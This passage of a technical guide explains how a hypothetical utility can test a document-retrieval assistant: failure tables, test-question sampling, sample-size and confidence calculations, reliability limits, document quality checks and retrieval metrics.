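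The shares will differ for other collections. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of its system's failures to retrieval overall, but 47% on a set of trivia questions about obscure facts. Automatic diagnosis is also still unreliable. Leung and colleagues' tool agreed with the human annotators about which stage was responsible only 58% of the time.

Leung and colleagues also tried to repair their system. They split documents at sentence boundaries and gave the model more passages, which cut the wrong answers from 832 to 534. But by their tool's count, answers with fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. The tool's labels are too rough to give that increase much weight, but it is a reason to repeat every test after a repair, including those for failures the repair wasn't meant to affect.

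For a utility, the larger gap is the failures that the lists exclude. Leung and colleagues deliberately leave out hostile inputs and faults in the documents. Their list and Barnett's together cover only three of the invented utility's ten rows: the wrong substation, the separated warning and the answer without evidence. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) covers a fourth, changes between model versions, among its fifteen failure modes. People who know the utility have to add superseded revisions, access permissions and blocked urgent questions.

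### FMEA and STPA applied to language model systems

Researchers have recently begun to apply the two methods to whole AI systems. Pan and colleagues' FMEA table lists twelve failure modes, including unsupported answers and poisoned retrieval, with their causes, warning signs and controls. It has no row for a guardrail that blocks a legitimate question. Their case studies concern self-driving cars and conventional machine learning, so they don't show how well the table would work for a document assistant.

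Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity categories adapted from FMEA to sort the faults of an AI system that processes audit documents. They planted errors in some document sets and ran the system 220 times. Their monitors could not distinguish the sets with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in the connections between components masked the difference. The study covers one immature system with synthetic documents, but its lesson is easy to apply. Before grading answers, the utility should confirm that passages, labels and version numbers pass from one component to the next.

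Hong and colleagues applied STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They observe that earlier work focused on the model and paid little attention to the components and people around it. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars and merged them into 50, then designed controls for three. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten system-level hazards. Generating a long list is now easy, so most of the effort goes into deciding which hazards matter.

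In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a language model tool that itself performs STPA. They found hazards that could also affect a utility's assistant, including unlogged calls to the model, unrecorded changes of model version and tampered input. They derived eight rules for governing the tool, then checked whether language models would arrive at the same rules from the tool's design. A pair of leading models recovered all eight, while a weaker pair recovered three. The check searched the output for matching wording, so it shows that a model raised a subject, not that the resulting rule would prevent harm. A utility that drafts its failure list with a language model should use a strong one and have its own staff review the list.

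### Turning each row into a test

The team turns a row into a test by deciding which fault to plant, what to ask the assistant, what the right response is and which records to keep. Each row can lead to two tests, one for the cause and one for the effect.

For the superseded revision, the invented utility tests the nightly comparison by withdrawing 20 documents in a test copy of the document system and checking the next morning whether the index has dropped all of them. The team then puts the 20 old revisions back into the index by hand and, for each document, asks one question about something that changed. The assistant should give the new value or abstain. The team saves the retrieved passages with the answers to check whether the passages support each correct answer.

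Some rows need paired questions. A guardrail that blocks nothing would let every urgent question through, so the team also has to include requests it should block. To test permissions, two people with different access rights ask for the same network diagram, and only one should receive it.

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA scenarios can be used to create test cases, and the capacitor example is easy to turn into one. The team posts a notice on the procedure for bank 3, asks the assistant the technician's question, follows the link and checks whether the notice appears before the waiting time.

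Test results then replace the guesses in the table. The invented utility assumed that the assistant would mistake a class 3 question for a look-up question once a year, or once in 7,300 questions at 20 class 3 questions a day. If testing shows one mistake in 20 instead, the occurrence score rises from 4 to 10.

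## Writing the test questions and deciding how many are needed

The tests in the failure table show whether the assistant can fail in a particular way. These tests create conditions that staff wouldn't normally meet, such as 20 withdrawn documents back in the index, so they can't be used to estimate how often staff would get a wrong answer. The acceptance limits are rates, so the utility also needs questions that resemble the ones its staff ask.

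Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which measures a failure rate. Zhao compares them to driving lessons, where an instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and the driving test, where an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner may drive. The number of faults is a poor guide to how often a system fails. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

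### Where the questions come from

The invented utility plans a test of 750 questions. Its documents contain the answers to 600 of them, five from each of 120 procedures. The other 150 have no answer in the documents. Every available source of questions is biased.

| Source | What it offers | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Staff's own words, and how often they look for something | Omits what staff ask a colleague because the search never finds it |
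| Experts | Hard questions and accurate technical detail | Official names, full sentences, and topics the experts know the documents cover |
| Past incidents | Questions where a wrong answer did harm | Too many rare events, and only those that someone reported |
| Failure table | Known weak points | Far more failures than in normal use |
| Language model | Hundreds of questions in minutes | Wording close to the source passage, and nearly always an answer in one place |

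Logs are the best basis for estimating an error rate, but they are incomplete. Some entries are only keywords, such as "cap bank 3 discharge", so the team should ask a technician what the full question would have been. The team can also ask a few crews to spend two weeks writing down every question they phone in to a colleague.

The utility could use model-written questions to tune its search, but not to choose a base model or to estimate how often staff will get wrong answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared model-written questions with human-labelled ones on four datasets, two of them proprietary. The model-written questions reliably ranked retrieval settings but did not consistently rank the models that generate the answers. The researchers suspect that the questions differed from real tasks and were written in a style that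 favoured some models.

The 150 unanswerable questions are hard to write. A question about company holidays is too easy a test because nothing in the collection resembles an answer. A better question asks for the oil volume of a transformer whose manual is missing from the collection but whose sister model's manual is included. Two people should independently search the collection for an answer before the team accepts the question. If the volume is in an old service bulletin, the test would mark a correct answer as a failure.

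### Sampling by frequency and by consequence

In reliability engineering, a system's operational profile is the kinds of demand placed on it and the probability of each. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping demands by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether evidence is available. The utility could group its questions by consequence class and by whether the answer is in running text or in a table.

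Of the 500 daily questions, 400 belong to class 1, 80 to class 2 and 20 to class 3. The assistant gives no written answers in class 3, so the utility tests those questions with the guardrails and divides the 600 test questions between the other two classes. A sample in proportion to use would contain 500 questions from class 1 and 100 from class 2. Even if the assistant answered all 100 correctly, the result would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%, but the limit for class 2 is 1%. The utility therefore takes 300 questions from each class.

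Because this sample no longer matches real use, the overall error rate must be weighted by how often staff ask each class of question. Suppose the assistant gets 15 of the class 1 questions wrong (5%) and 6 of the class 2 questions (2%). The unweighted rate is 21 out of 600, or 3.5%. Staff ask class 1 questions five times as often, so they would see a rate of (5 × 5% + 1 × 2%) ÷ 6, or 4.5%. The utility can use the weighted rate to forecast its workload, but it should compare each class's rate with that class's limit.

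When the team draws 60 procedures per class, it should make each procedure's chance of being drawn proportional to how often staff open it. If all were equally likely to be drawn, a procedure that staff open twice a year would count as much as one they open every day.

### Keeping the final set sealed

Developers need questions to use while they adjust the search and the instructions to the base model. If they use the final 750, they will gradually fit the assistant to those questions, and its score will rise faster than its quality. The utility should give them a separate set and keep the final one away from the vendor and out of the assistant's index. It should put all questions about a procedure in the same set, since a developer who fixes the assistant's answer to one will probably improve its answers to the others. NIST similarly uses blind test data, which is unavailable to the models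 in advance, in an evaluation programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

A sealed set of questions works only once, so if the assistant fails and the team fixes the errors it saw, the next attempt needs new questions. Even with new questions, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An assistant that is just bad enough that it should fail has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, but over five attempts the chance of at least one pass rises to 23%.

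### Marking the right passages and answers

Before the test, experts write down what counts as correct for each question. They record the facts an answer must contain, any condition that would change what the user does, and every passage that supports the answer. They should identify a passage by document, revision and section, because its number in the index changes whenever someone splits the documents differently. The utility will also need the recorded passages to score the search separately from the answers.

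Experts can disagree about whether an answer is right, so two of them should grade a pilot batch independently. Suppose they grade 100 answers from the invented assistant:

| | Expert B: right | Expert B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: right | 85 | 5 |
| Expert A: wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the answers right, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

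κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both say "right" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both say "wrong" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is so low because, of the 15 answers in the table that at least one expert marked wrong, both experts marked only five wrong.

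Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, so the team should keep the full table as well. The ten disputed answers are the bigger problem here, because if experts disagree about one answer in ten, no number of questions will show that the error rate is below 1%. The team should discuss those answers, clarify the marking rules and grade a new batch. Agreement also doesn't prove that the grades are correct because, as Zhao points out, it cannot reveal a bias that all the graders share. Two engineers who both remember the withdrawn revision will agree on the wrong waiting time, so they should grade with the controlled document open.

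### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose the assistant's true error rate is p and the questions are independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time still has a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without an error, so a perfect score on 100 questions is weak evidence.

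To claim an error rate below p, the utility wants a perfect score to be unlikely if the true rate is p or higher. It sets that chance at α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(α), and therefore:

n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, the formula gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Questions needed, all answered correctly |
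|---|---|
| Error rate below 8% | 36 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Error rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an assistant answers all n test questions correctly, the result supports a failure rate below about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many questions. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to show that a claim of one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. A lower confidence level requires fewer tests. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns software that learns by trial and error, 45 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The same claim at 95% confidence would take 59 tests.

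A single error raises the requirement considerably. The utility then has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the utility needs at least 299 questions if it allows no errors, or 473 if it allows one. It has to choose between these two plans before the test. A team that plans for 299 questions, sees one error and then adds another 174 has two chances to pass, so its confidence is below 95%.

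The plan that allows no errors needs the fewest questions, but it rejects many good assistants. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the class 2 limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. A longer test that allows a few errors passes good assistants more often without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

### Why related questions count for less

The invented utility's 600 questions are not independent, because they were written in groups of five, with each group drawn from a single procedure. If the import software garbles a procedure's main table, the assistant may get all five wrong. If the procedure is short and clear, the assistant will probably get all five right, and the fifth correct answer adds little information to the first four.

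Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are. At ρ = 0 the questions are effectively independent, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as a single question. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 600 questions are equivalent to about 273 independent ones. This is fewer than the 299 needed to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, even with a perfect score. The 300 class 2 questions are equivalent to only 136 independent ones, and a perfect score on those supports a claim that the rate is below 2.2%.

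Real test sets show effects of this size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between samples of questions, with and without adjusting for groups of related questions. The adjustment raised the standard error by a factor of 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per text. The factor was 1.9 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and 3 on DROP, which has about 16 questions per text. Solving the formula above for ρ gives roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the utility until it has its own data. The utility should estimate ρ from a pilot, because ρ cannot be calculated from a perfect score, which has no variation.

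To support the 1% limit for class 2, the utility could ask one question about each of 299 procedures, or five about each of 132. The first plan needs fewer than half as many questions, but the experts have to read more than twice as many procedures. Until the utility does one of these, its test can support approval only for class 1.

### Confidence intervals, repeated runs and paired comparisons

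When the assistant makes some errors, the utility needs a range for the true rate. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error of a score s on n independent questions is then:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the invented assistant gets 15 of the 300 class 1 questions wrong, its error rate is 5% and the standard error is 1.26 points, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 7.5%. The whole interval is below the 8% limit. But the questions come in groups of five, and adjusting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.2, or about 1.5. The interval then runs from 1.3% to 8.7%, so we cannot conclude that the assistant meets the limit. That would require about 11 errors or fewer.

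Abstentions widen the interval further. The utility calculates errors as a share of answers given, so if the assistant abstains on 60 of the 300 questions, the error rate is based on only 240 answers.

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The formula is unreliable when errors are few. With no errors, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the utility knew for certain that the assistant never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that confidence intervals based on the theorem are unsuitable for specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A utility's test is of this kind, so the utility should use the exact binomial method (also called Clopper–Pearson), which gives the figures of 299 and 473 above and is available in statistical software.

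In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends a more elaborate approach, generalised linear mixed models, which also estimate how difficult each question is. NIST tested them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Asking each question several times, as EPRI did, reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's varying answers. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetitions could never cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Asking 600 questions three times therefore doesn't produce 1,800 independent results. Repetition is still worthwhile because it reveals inconsistent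 answers. If the assistant gets a question right in two runs out of three, a third of the people who ask it will get a wrong answer. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to make scores steadier. The utility should test at the setting its staff will use.

**Paired comparisons.** To compare two versions of the assistant, the utility should give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. Some questions are hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) suggests that only pairing can greatly reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

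In the earlier example, web search raised a score on 2,000 questions by one point. Calculated from the two total scores alone, the margin of error on that gain is about 2 points, so the gain could be chance. If the utility compares the results question by question and finds that search corrected 20 answers and introduced no new errors, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points and the gain is real. If search corrected 140 answers and introduced 120 new errors, the margin is 1.6 points and the utility can't tell whether search helped.

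A test needs more questions to detect smaller differences. Miller estimates that it takes 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Under the same assumptions, 600 independent questions would detect a 3.8-point difference. The invented utility's questions are grouped, so its test would probably detect only larger differences.

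### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

For class 3, the invented utility might want no more than one wrong answer in ten years. At 20 questions a day, that is one wrong answer in 73,000, so under the zero-failure rule the assistant would have to answer about 219,000 test questions without an error. If an expert needs ten minutes to write and grade each question, the test would take about 20 years of full-time work.

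Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, generalized this difficulty. They considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft equipment. They showed that if a program has run for some period without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is only one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

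The invented utility can apply the same reasoning to a perfect score on 299 class 2 questions. Staff ask 80 such questions a day, so without other evidence there is an even chance that the first wrong answer will come within four days. The 1% limit is modest, since even a perfect score is still compatible with it.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

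They then considered evidence other than testing, and found limits there too:

- A developer's good record helps only a little. After five successes in five similar projects, and with no other evidence, the chance that the sixth succeeds is 6 in 7.
- Independent versions of a program that check each other do improve reliability, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A second language model that checks the first could have the same weakness.
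- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but in their view it still falls far short of the reliability required in aviation. Their most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. The invented utility does this in class 3 by showing a link to the controlled procedure instead of an answer.

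People have often cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the marking of results. This applies well to language models, because a utility can generate 219,000 questions in an afternoon but can't have experts check all the answers.

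### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability expressing what the assessor believed before the test, and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini also used these methods, and concluded that claims of very high reliability need very strong priors. Researchers have since disputed how to use prior evidence without assuming evidence they don't have.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for only one belief: a probability θ that the system already meets a strict target ε. They then assume the worst case that fits this belief. For a test without failures, the worst case is a system that either just meets ε or only just misses the claimed rate p. Solving their formula for the number of tests needed to reach confidence c gives:

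n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p)]

They applied the method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The target for the cars was 100 times stricter than this claim. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the stricter target needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

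For the invented utility's class 2 claim, suppose the strict target is an error rate of 0.1%. A team that is 90% sure the assistant meets this target needs 83 correct answers to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A team that is 50% sure needs 326, and one that is 10% sure needs 569. The classical figure of 299 is between the first two.

Using fewer test questions is justified only if there are good grounds for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues base such confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The utility has comparable grounds for confidence in its class 3 links, which come from a register, but not in text that a language model writes. A vendor's assurance or a high benchmark score wouldn't justify 90% confidence either, so a utility with a new assistant should probably plan for the larger numbers of questions. The later paper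 *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) acknowledges that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

Salako and Zhao (2022) found, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that a long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence when the assessor is unsure whether the tests are independent. The system might be reliable, but the tests might also have been too easy or the graders might have missed errors, and these explanations become more plausible as the run gets longer. If the invented assistant answered all 600 questions correctly, the team should first check the questions and the marking.

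Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m uses without failing, given the assessor's partial beliefs. A manager may find a statement about the next 80 questions easier to judge than a bound on the failure rate, but the calculation depends on the same beliefs.

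### The tested mix and the tested version

All these figures describe a particular mix of questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that Miller's method doesn't model the operational profile, meaning how often users ask each kind of question, but assumes that the test questions represent it. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on how often users were assumed to ask each kind.

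Suppose the invented assistant gets 3% of class 1 questions wrong when the answer is in text and 13% when it is in a table. If one question in five is about a table, the overall error rate is 5%. During a storm, crews look up ratings and part numbers, and half the questions are about tables. The error rate then rises to 8%, which is the limit, even though nobody has changed the assistant. The utility should therefore report results by group so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of questions changes.

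A good mix of questions also varies in wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Current models may be much less sensitive, but a test written entirely in tidy sentences can't show how the assistant handles a crew's abbreviations.

The figures also apply to only one version of the assistant. Zhao counts the model, its instructions, retrieval, filters and request routing as parts of the version. Zhao recommends recording the marking rules separately, since a stricter grader can raise the error rate of an unchanged assistant. The description of the version should also include the date of the utility's document collection.

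Zhao suggests stating the users, the unit of use, the kind of failure, the limit and the version in one claim. For the invented utility, the claim could read: "For class 2 questions from maintenance planners, in the mix logged from January to June, version 1.0 of the assistant gives wrong answers less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence." If the vendor replaces the base model in July, the utility has no evidence that the claim holds for the new version until it tests again.

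## Checking the documents and whether the right passages are found

The 750 test questions will show how often the assistant is wrong, but not why. The base model may have misinterpreted the right passage, the search may have missed it, or the passage may not be in the index. The invented utility should start by checking the documents, because the search can only find passages that are in the index.

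### Missing, withdrawn and duplicate documents

The utility's register lists all 12,000 controlled documents with their current revisions. A short program can compare the register with the index to find documents that are missing from the index and documents that should not be in it. A match shows only that a file was added, because a scanned PDF can enter the index without any readable text. Someone should therefore also open a sample of documents and search the index for a sentence from the last page of each.

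Withdrawn revisions need special care because a search by meaning can barely distinguish them from current ones. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersionRAG* with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documentation. For a question about version 2.0 of a programming library, a standard search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven. The pages for later versions described a setting that version 2.0 doesn't have. With standard retrieval, four language models correctly answered 34 to 58% of the software questions and 21 to 26% of questions on amended British legislation. One model's score on the software questions rose from 40.5% to 85.5% when a filter restricted the search to the right document and version.

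A language model wrote those questions, and the researchers spread them evenly over question types, so a utility should expect different percentages. The invented utility also has an easier task because it can delete old revisions from the index, but its assistant then can't answer questions about when an inspection interval changed. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that often neither version of a document states such a change, so their system works out the differences between versions in advance. The invented utility's statement of use covers only current revisions, so its assistant should abstain from questions about changes.

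Duplicates can crowd other passages out of the base model's prompt. If the same safety notice is in the collection under four numbers, its copies can fill four of the five places for retrieved passages. But manuals for sister transformers can be almost identical and both be necessary, so a person should check each suspected pair before anyone deletes a file.

The collection changes every week, so these checks have to be repeated. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval assistant at Ontario Power Generation. Its team loads updated documents into a test copy, checks for duplicates, missing labels and passages of unusual length, and asks a fixed set of questions. The documents go live only if the results are good enough. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded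 evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily program at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, that compares a fingerprint of each record's content with the one from its last update. This comparison would also catch a file that someone edited without changing its revision number, which a check against the register would miss.

### Scans, tables and units

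Scanned pages are images that software must convert to text, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) points out that retrieval systems read only the converted text and cannot correct it, so OCR errors carry through to the rest of the assistant.

The share of characters that OCR software reads correctly is a poor guide to whether the text is usable. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which someone crossed out "ninety (90)" days and wrote "sixty (60)". The software read every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, so the text became "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". Engineers mark up drawings in the same way. On documents where bold, colour or strikethrough carried meaning, the text was 82.9% accurate, but a system that retrieved from it answered only 52.8% of questions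 correctly.

Tables are harder still. One program scored 91.8% for tables on a standard benchmark but 52.5% on Sun and colleagues' documents. They deliberately chose 570 difficult documents, with education, government and technology as the largest groups, so scores on a utility's tables may be higher or lower. Errors can be hard to notice from the output alone. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a program left out one label and its 25% weight but kept the labels next to it.

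Units are often lost from tables because the column heading gives the unit once and the cells contain only numbers. If the splitting software separates the heading from the lower rows, a passage may contain "1,200" with nothing to show whether it means amperes or volts. Whoever checks a value should therefore compare the number, its unit, its row and its column with the original page.

### Labels, and a sample for each fault

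The search can use labels to exclude documents that don't apply. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* mentions filters for jurisdiction, voltage level and effective date. A wrong label does more harm than a poor ranking, because it removes the document from the search. Dates are a common source of error. If the utility approves a procedure in March and it takes effect in June, a filter that uses the approval date will give staff the wrong rule for three months.

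The invented utility could check its collection like this:

| Possible fault | Check | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Compare register and index; search for a sentence from the last page | All numbers; 100 documents by hand |
| Superseded revision | Compare revision numbers; search for wording that only the old revision contained | All numbers; 50 recent changes by hand |
| Duplicate | Ask whether near-identical passages are copies or belong to different equipment | 100 pairs |
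| Bad scan or drawing | Compare the text with the page image, including crossed-out values | 100 pages |
| Damaged table | Compare cells with the original, including row and column | 3 cells from each of 100 tables |
| Wrong or missing unit | Compare value and unit with the original | 100 values from running text and drawings |
| Wrong label | Compare site, voltage and effective date with the title page | 100 documents |

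If a random sample of 100 documents contains no faults, this suggests a fault rate below about 3%, which could still mean 360 faulty documents in this collection. The utility should take extra samples where it expects trouble, such as among the oldest scans or the documents from a site it bought from another company. It should report those results separately, since including them would distort the estimate for the whole collection.

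### Live data in the prompt

The hypothetical assistant uses only documents. If the utility later adds equipment readings to the prompt, it will also need to check freshness (the age of the latest reading) and continuity (the longest gap between readings over a period). A ten-minute-old breaker position could be dangerously out of date, while an oil temperature of the same age might be fine, so each type of reading needs its own limit.

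Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Data Foundations for AI-Driven Analytics in Distributed IoT*, ran such checks before a language model diagnosed faults in networked devices. The model may give a full diagnosis only if no key field is empty, timestamps are within five seconds and no gap between readings exceeds 60 seconds. When they bypassed the checks and gave the model incomplete data from a disconnected sensor, it blamed a thermal shutdown caused by high processor use. With the checks on, it replied that it had too little fresh data. This was a single comparison in a trial with ten simulated devices. Elsewhere the paper counts only gaps longer than 60 minutes, so a utility shouldn't copy the limits on this evidence.

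A stuck sensor that sends the same value every ten seconds would pass both checks. The utility should also flag readings that stay constant for too long or fall outside the physically possible range.

### Measuring what the search finds

Once the documents are sound, the team can score the search by itself. It asks each test question, records the ranked list of passages, and compares the list with the passages that the experts marked as relevant. Four measures are common, and k is the number of top-ranked passages that count:

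recall@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages

precision@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k

reciprocal rank = 1 ÷ rank of the first relevant passage

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible order

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) divides the relevance of each passage in the top k by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the results, so lower-ranked passages count for less. In the binary version, relevance is 1 or 0.

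Suppose a planner at the invented utility asks how often to inspect the tap changer of transformer T4, the part that adjusts its voltage. Three passages are relevant: the normal interval, a shorter interval for heavily used units, and a warning to lock the motor drive before opening the cover. The search ranks the normal interval second and the shorter one fifth, but the warning is not in the top five.

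- Recall@5 is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.
- Precision@5 is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.
- DCG@5 is 1 ÷ log₂(3) + 1 ÷ log₂(6), or 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. The best order would put the three passages at ranks 1 to 3 and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. nDCG@5 is therefore 1.02 ÷ 2.13, or about 0.48.

Recall matters most for this assistant, because the base model receives only five passages and cannot use any that the search leaves out. Precision is harder to interpret. This question has only three relevant passages, so even a perfect search has a precision@5 of 0.6 and could not meet a target of 0.8.

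In the Ontario pilot, Mercier and colleagues compared their assistant with staff who searched by hand. Precision@5 averaged 0.72 with the assistant and 0.56 by hand, mean reciprocal rank was 0.58 against 0.43, and nDCG@5 was 0.66 against 0.51. The test had only 30 prompts, and the precision gain may have been due to chance (p = 0.096). The researchers did not report recall. On average, 3.6 of the five passages the assistant returned were relevant, but the one a planner needed most could still have been missing.

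### Good answers from a failed search

The clearest evidence that a system can answer well even when its search fails comes from grid codes, the rules that power plants and other equipment must meet to connect to a grid. In *GridCodex*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a Huawei system of the same name on 148 questions about the codes of four jurisdictions. They compared a language model without retrieval, one with plain retrieval, and GridCodex, which rewrites each question before the search. Recall@30 measures whether the top 30 passages contained the necessary information, and quality is scored from 0 to 1.

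| Jurisdiction | No retrieval: quality | Plain retrieval: recall@30 | Plain retrieval: quality | GridCodex: recall@30 | GridCodex: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Netherlands | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| European Union | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Bangladesh | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For Bangladesh, plain retrieval never found the necessary information, yet its answers scored 0.81. They also scored 0.98 for agreement with the wrong passages it retrieved. An operator that looked only at these two scores would have concluded that retrieval worked. In Hong Kong and the Netherlands, answers were worse with plain retrieval than without retrieval.

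GridCodex's gains are large but hard to generalize. The question set is private to Huawei, and the model that wrote the answers also graded them. The rewriting both explained technical terms and translated questions into English, so the results don't show which of the two helped. A utility whose staff and documents share a language wouldn't benefit from the translation. The invented utility also passes only five passages to its base model, far fewer than GridCodex's 30, so it needs to know recall@5.

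### Separate scores for warnings and current revisions

In the tap-changer example, recall@5 would be the same if the search had found the warning and missed the normal interval. That failure would be much easier to notice because the planner would get no interval, whereas an answer that lacks only the warning looks complete.

Warnings are also harder to find, since they often use different words from the question. In *RAGuard*, Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) matched each of 100 offshore wind maintenance questions with the right technical passage and with the relevant clauses of two British regulations, on work equipment and on working at height. A standard vector search, which compares embeddings, returned the technical passage in its top ten results for 92.5% of the questions, but a required safety clause for only 9%.

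RAGuard searches technical and safety documents separately and reserves places for each. With three places for technical passages and seven for safety, it found a safety clause for 92% of the questions, but the technical passage for only 53.5%. A variant called SafetyClamp, with five places for each, reached 95% and 79%. These figures come from the paper's table of best settings, but the discussion that follows gives much lower safety recall, at about 4% for the standard search, 52% for RAGuard and 44% for SafetyClamp. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also used the same 100 questions to choose from 1,330 combinations of settings and to measure the results, so the figures are probably higher than they would be on new questions.

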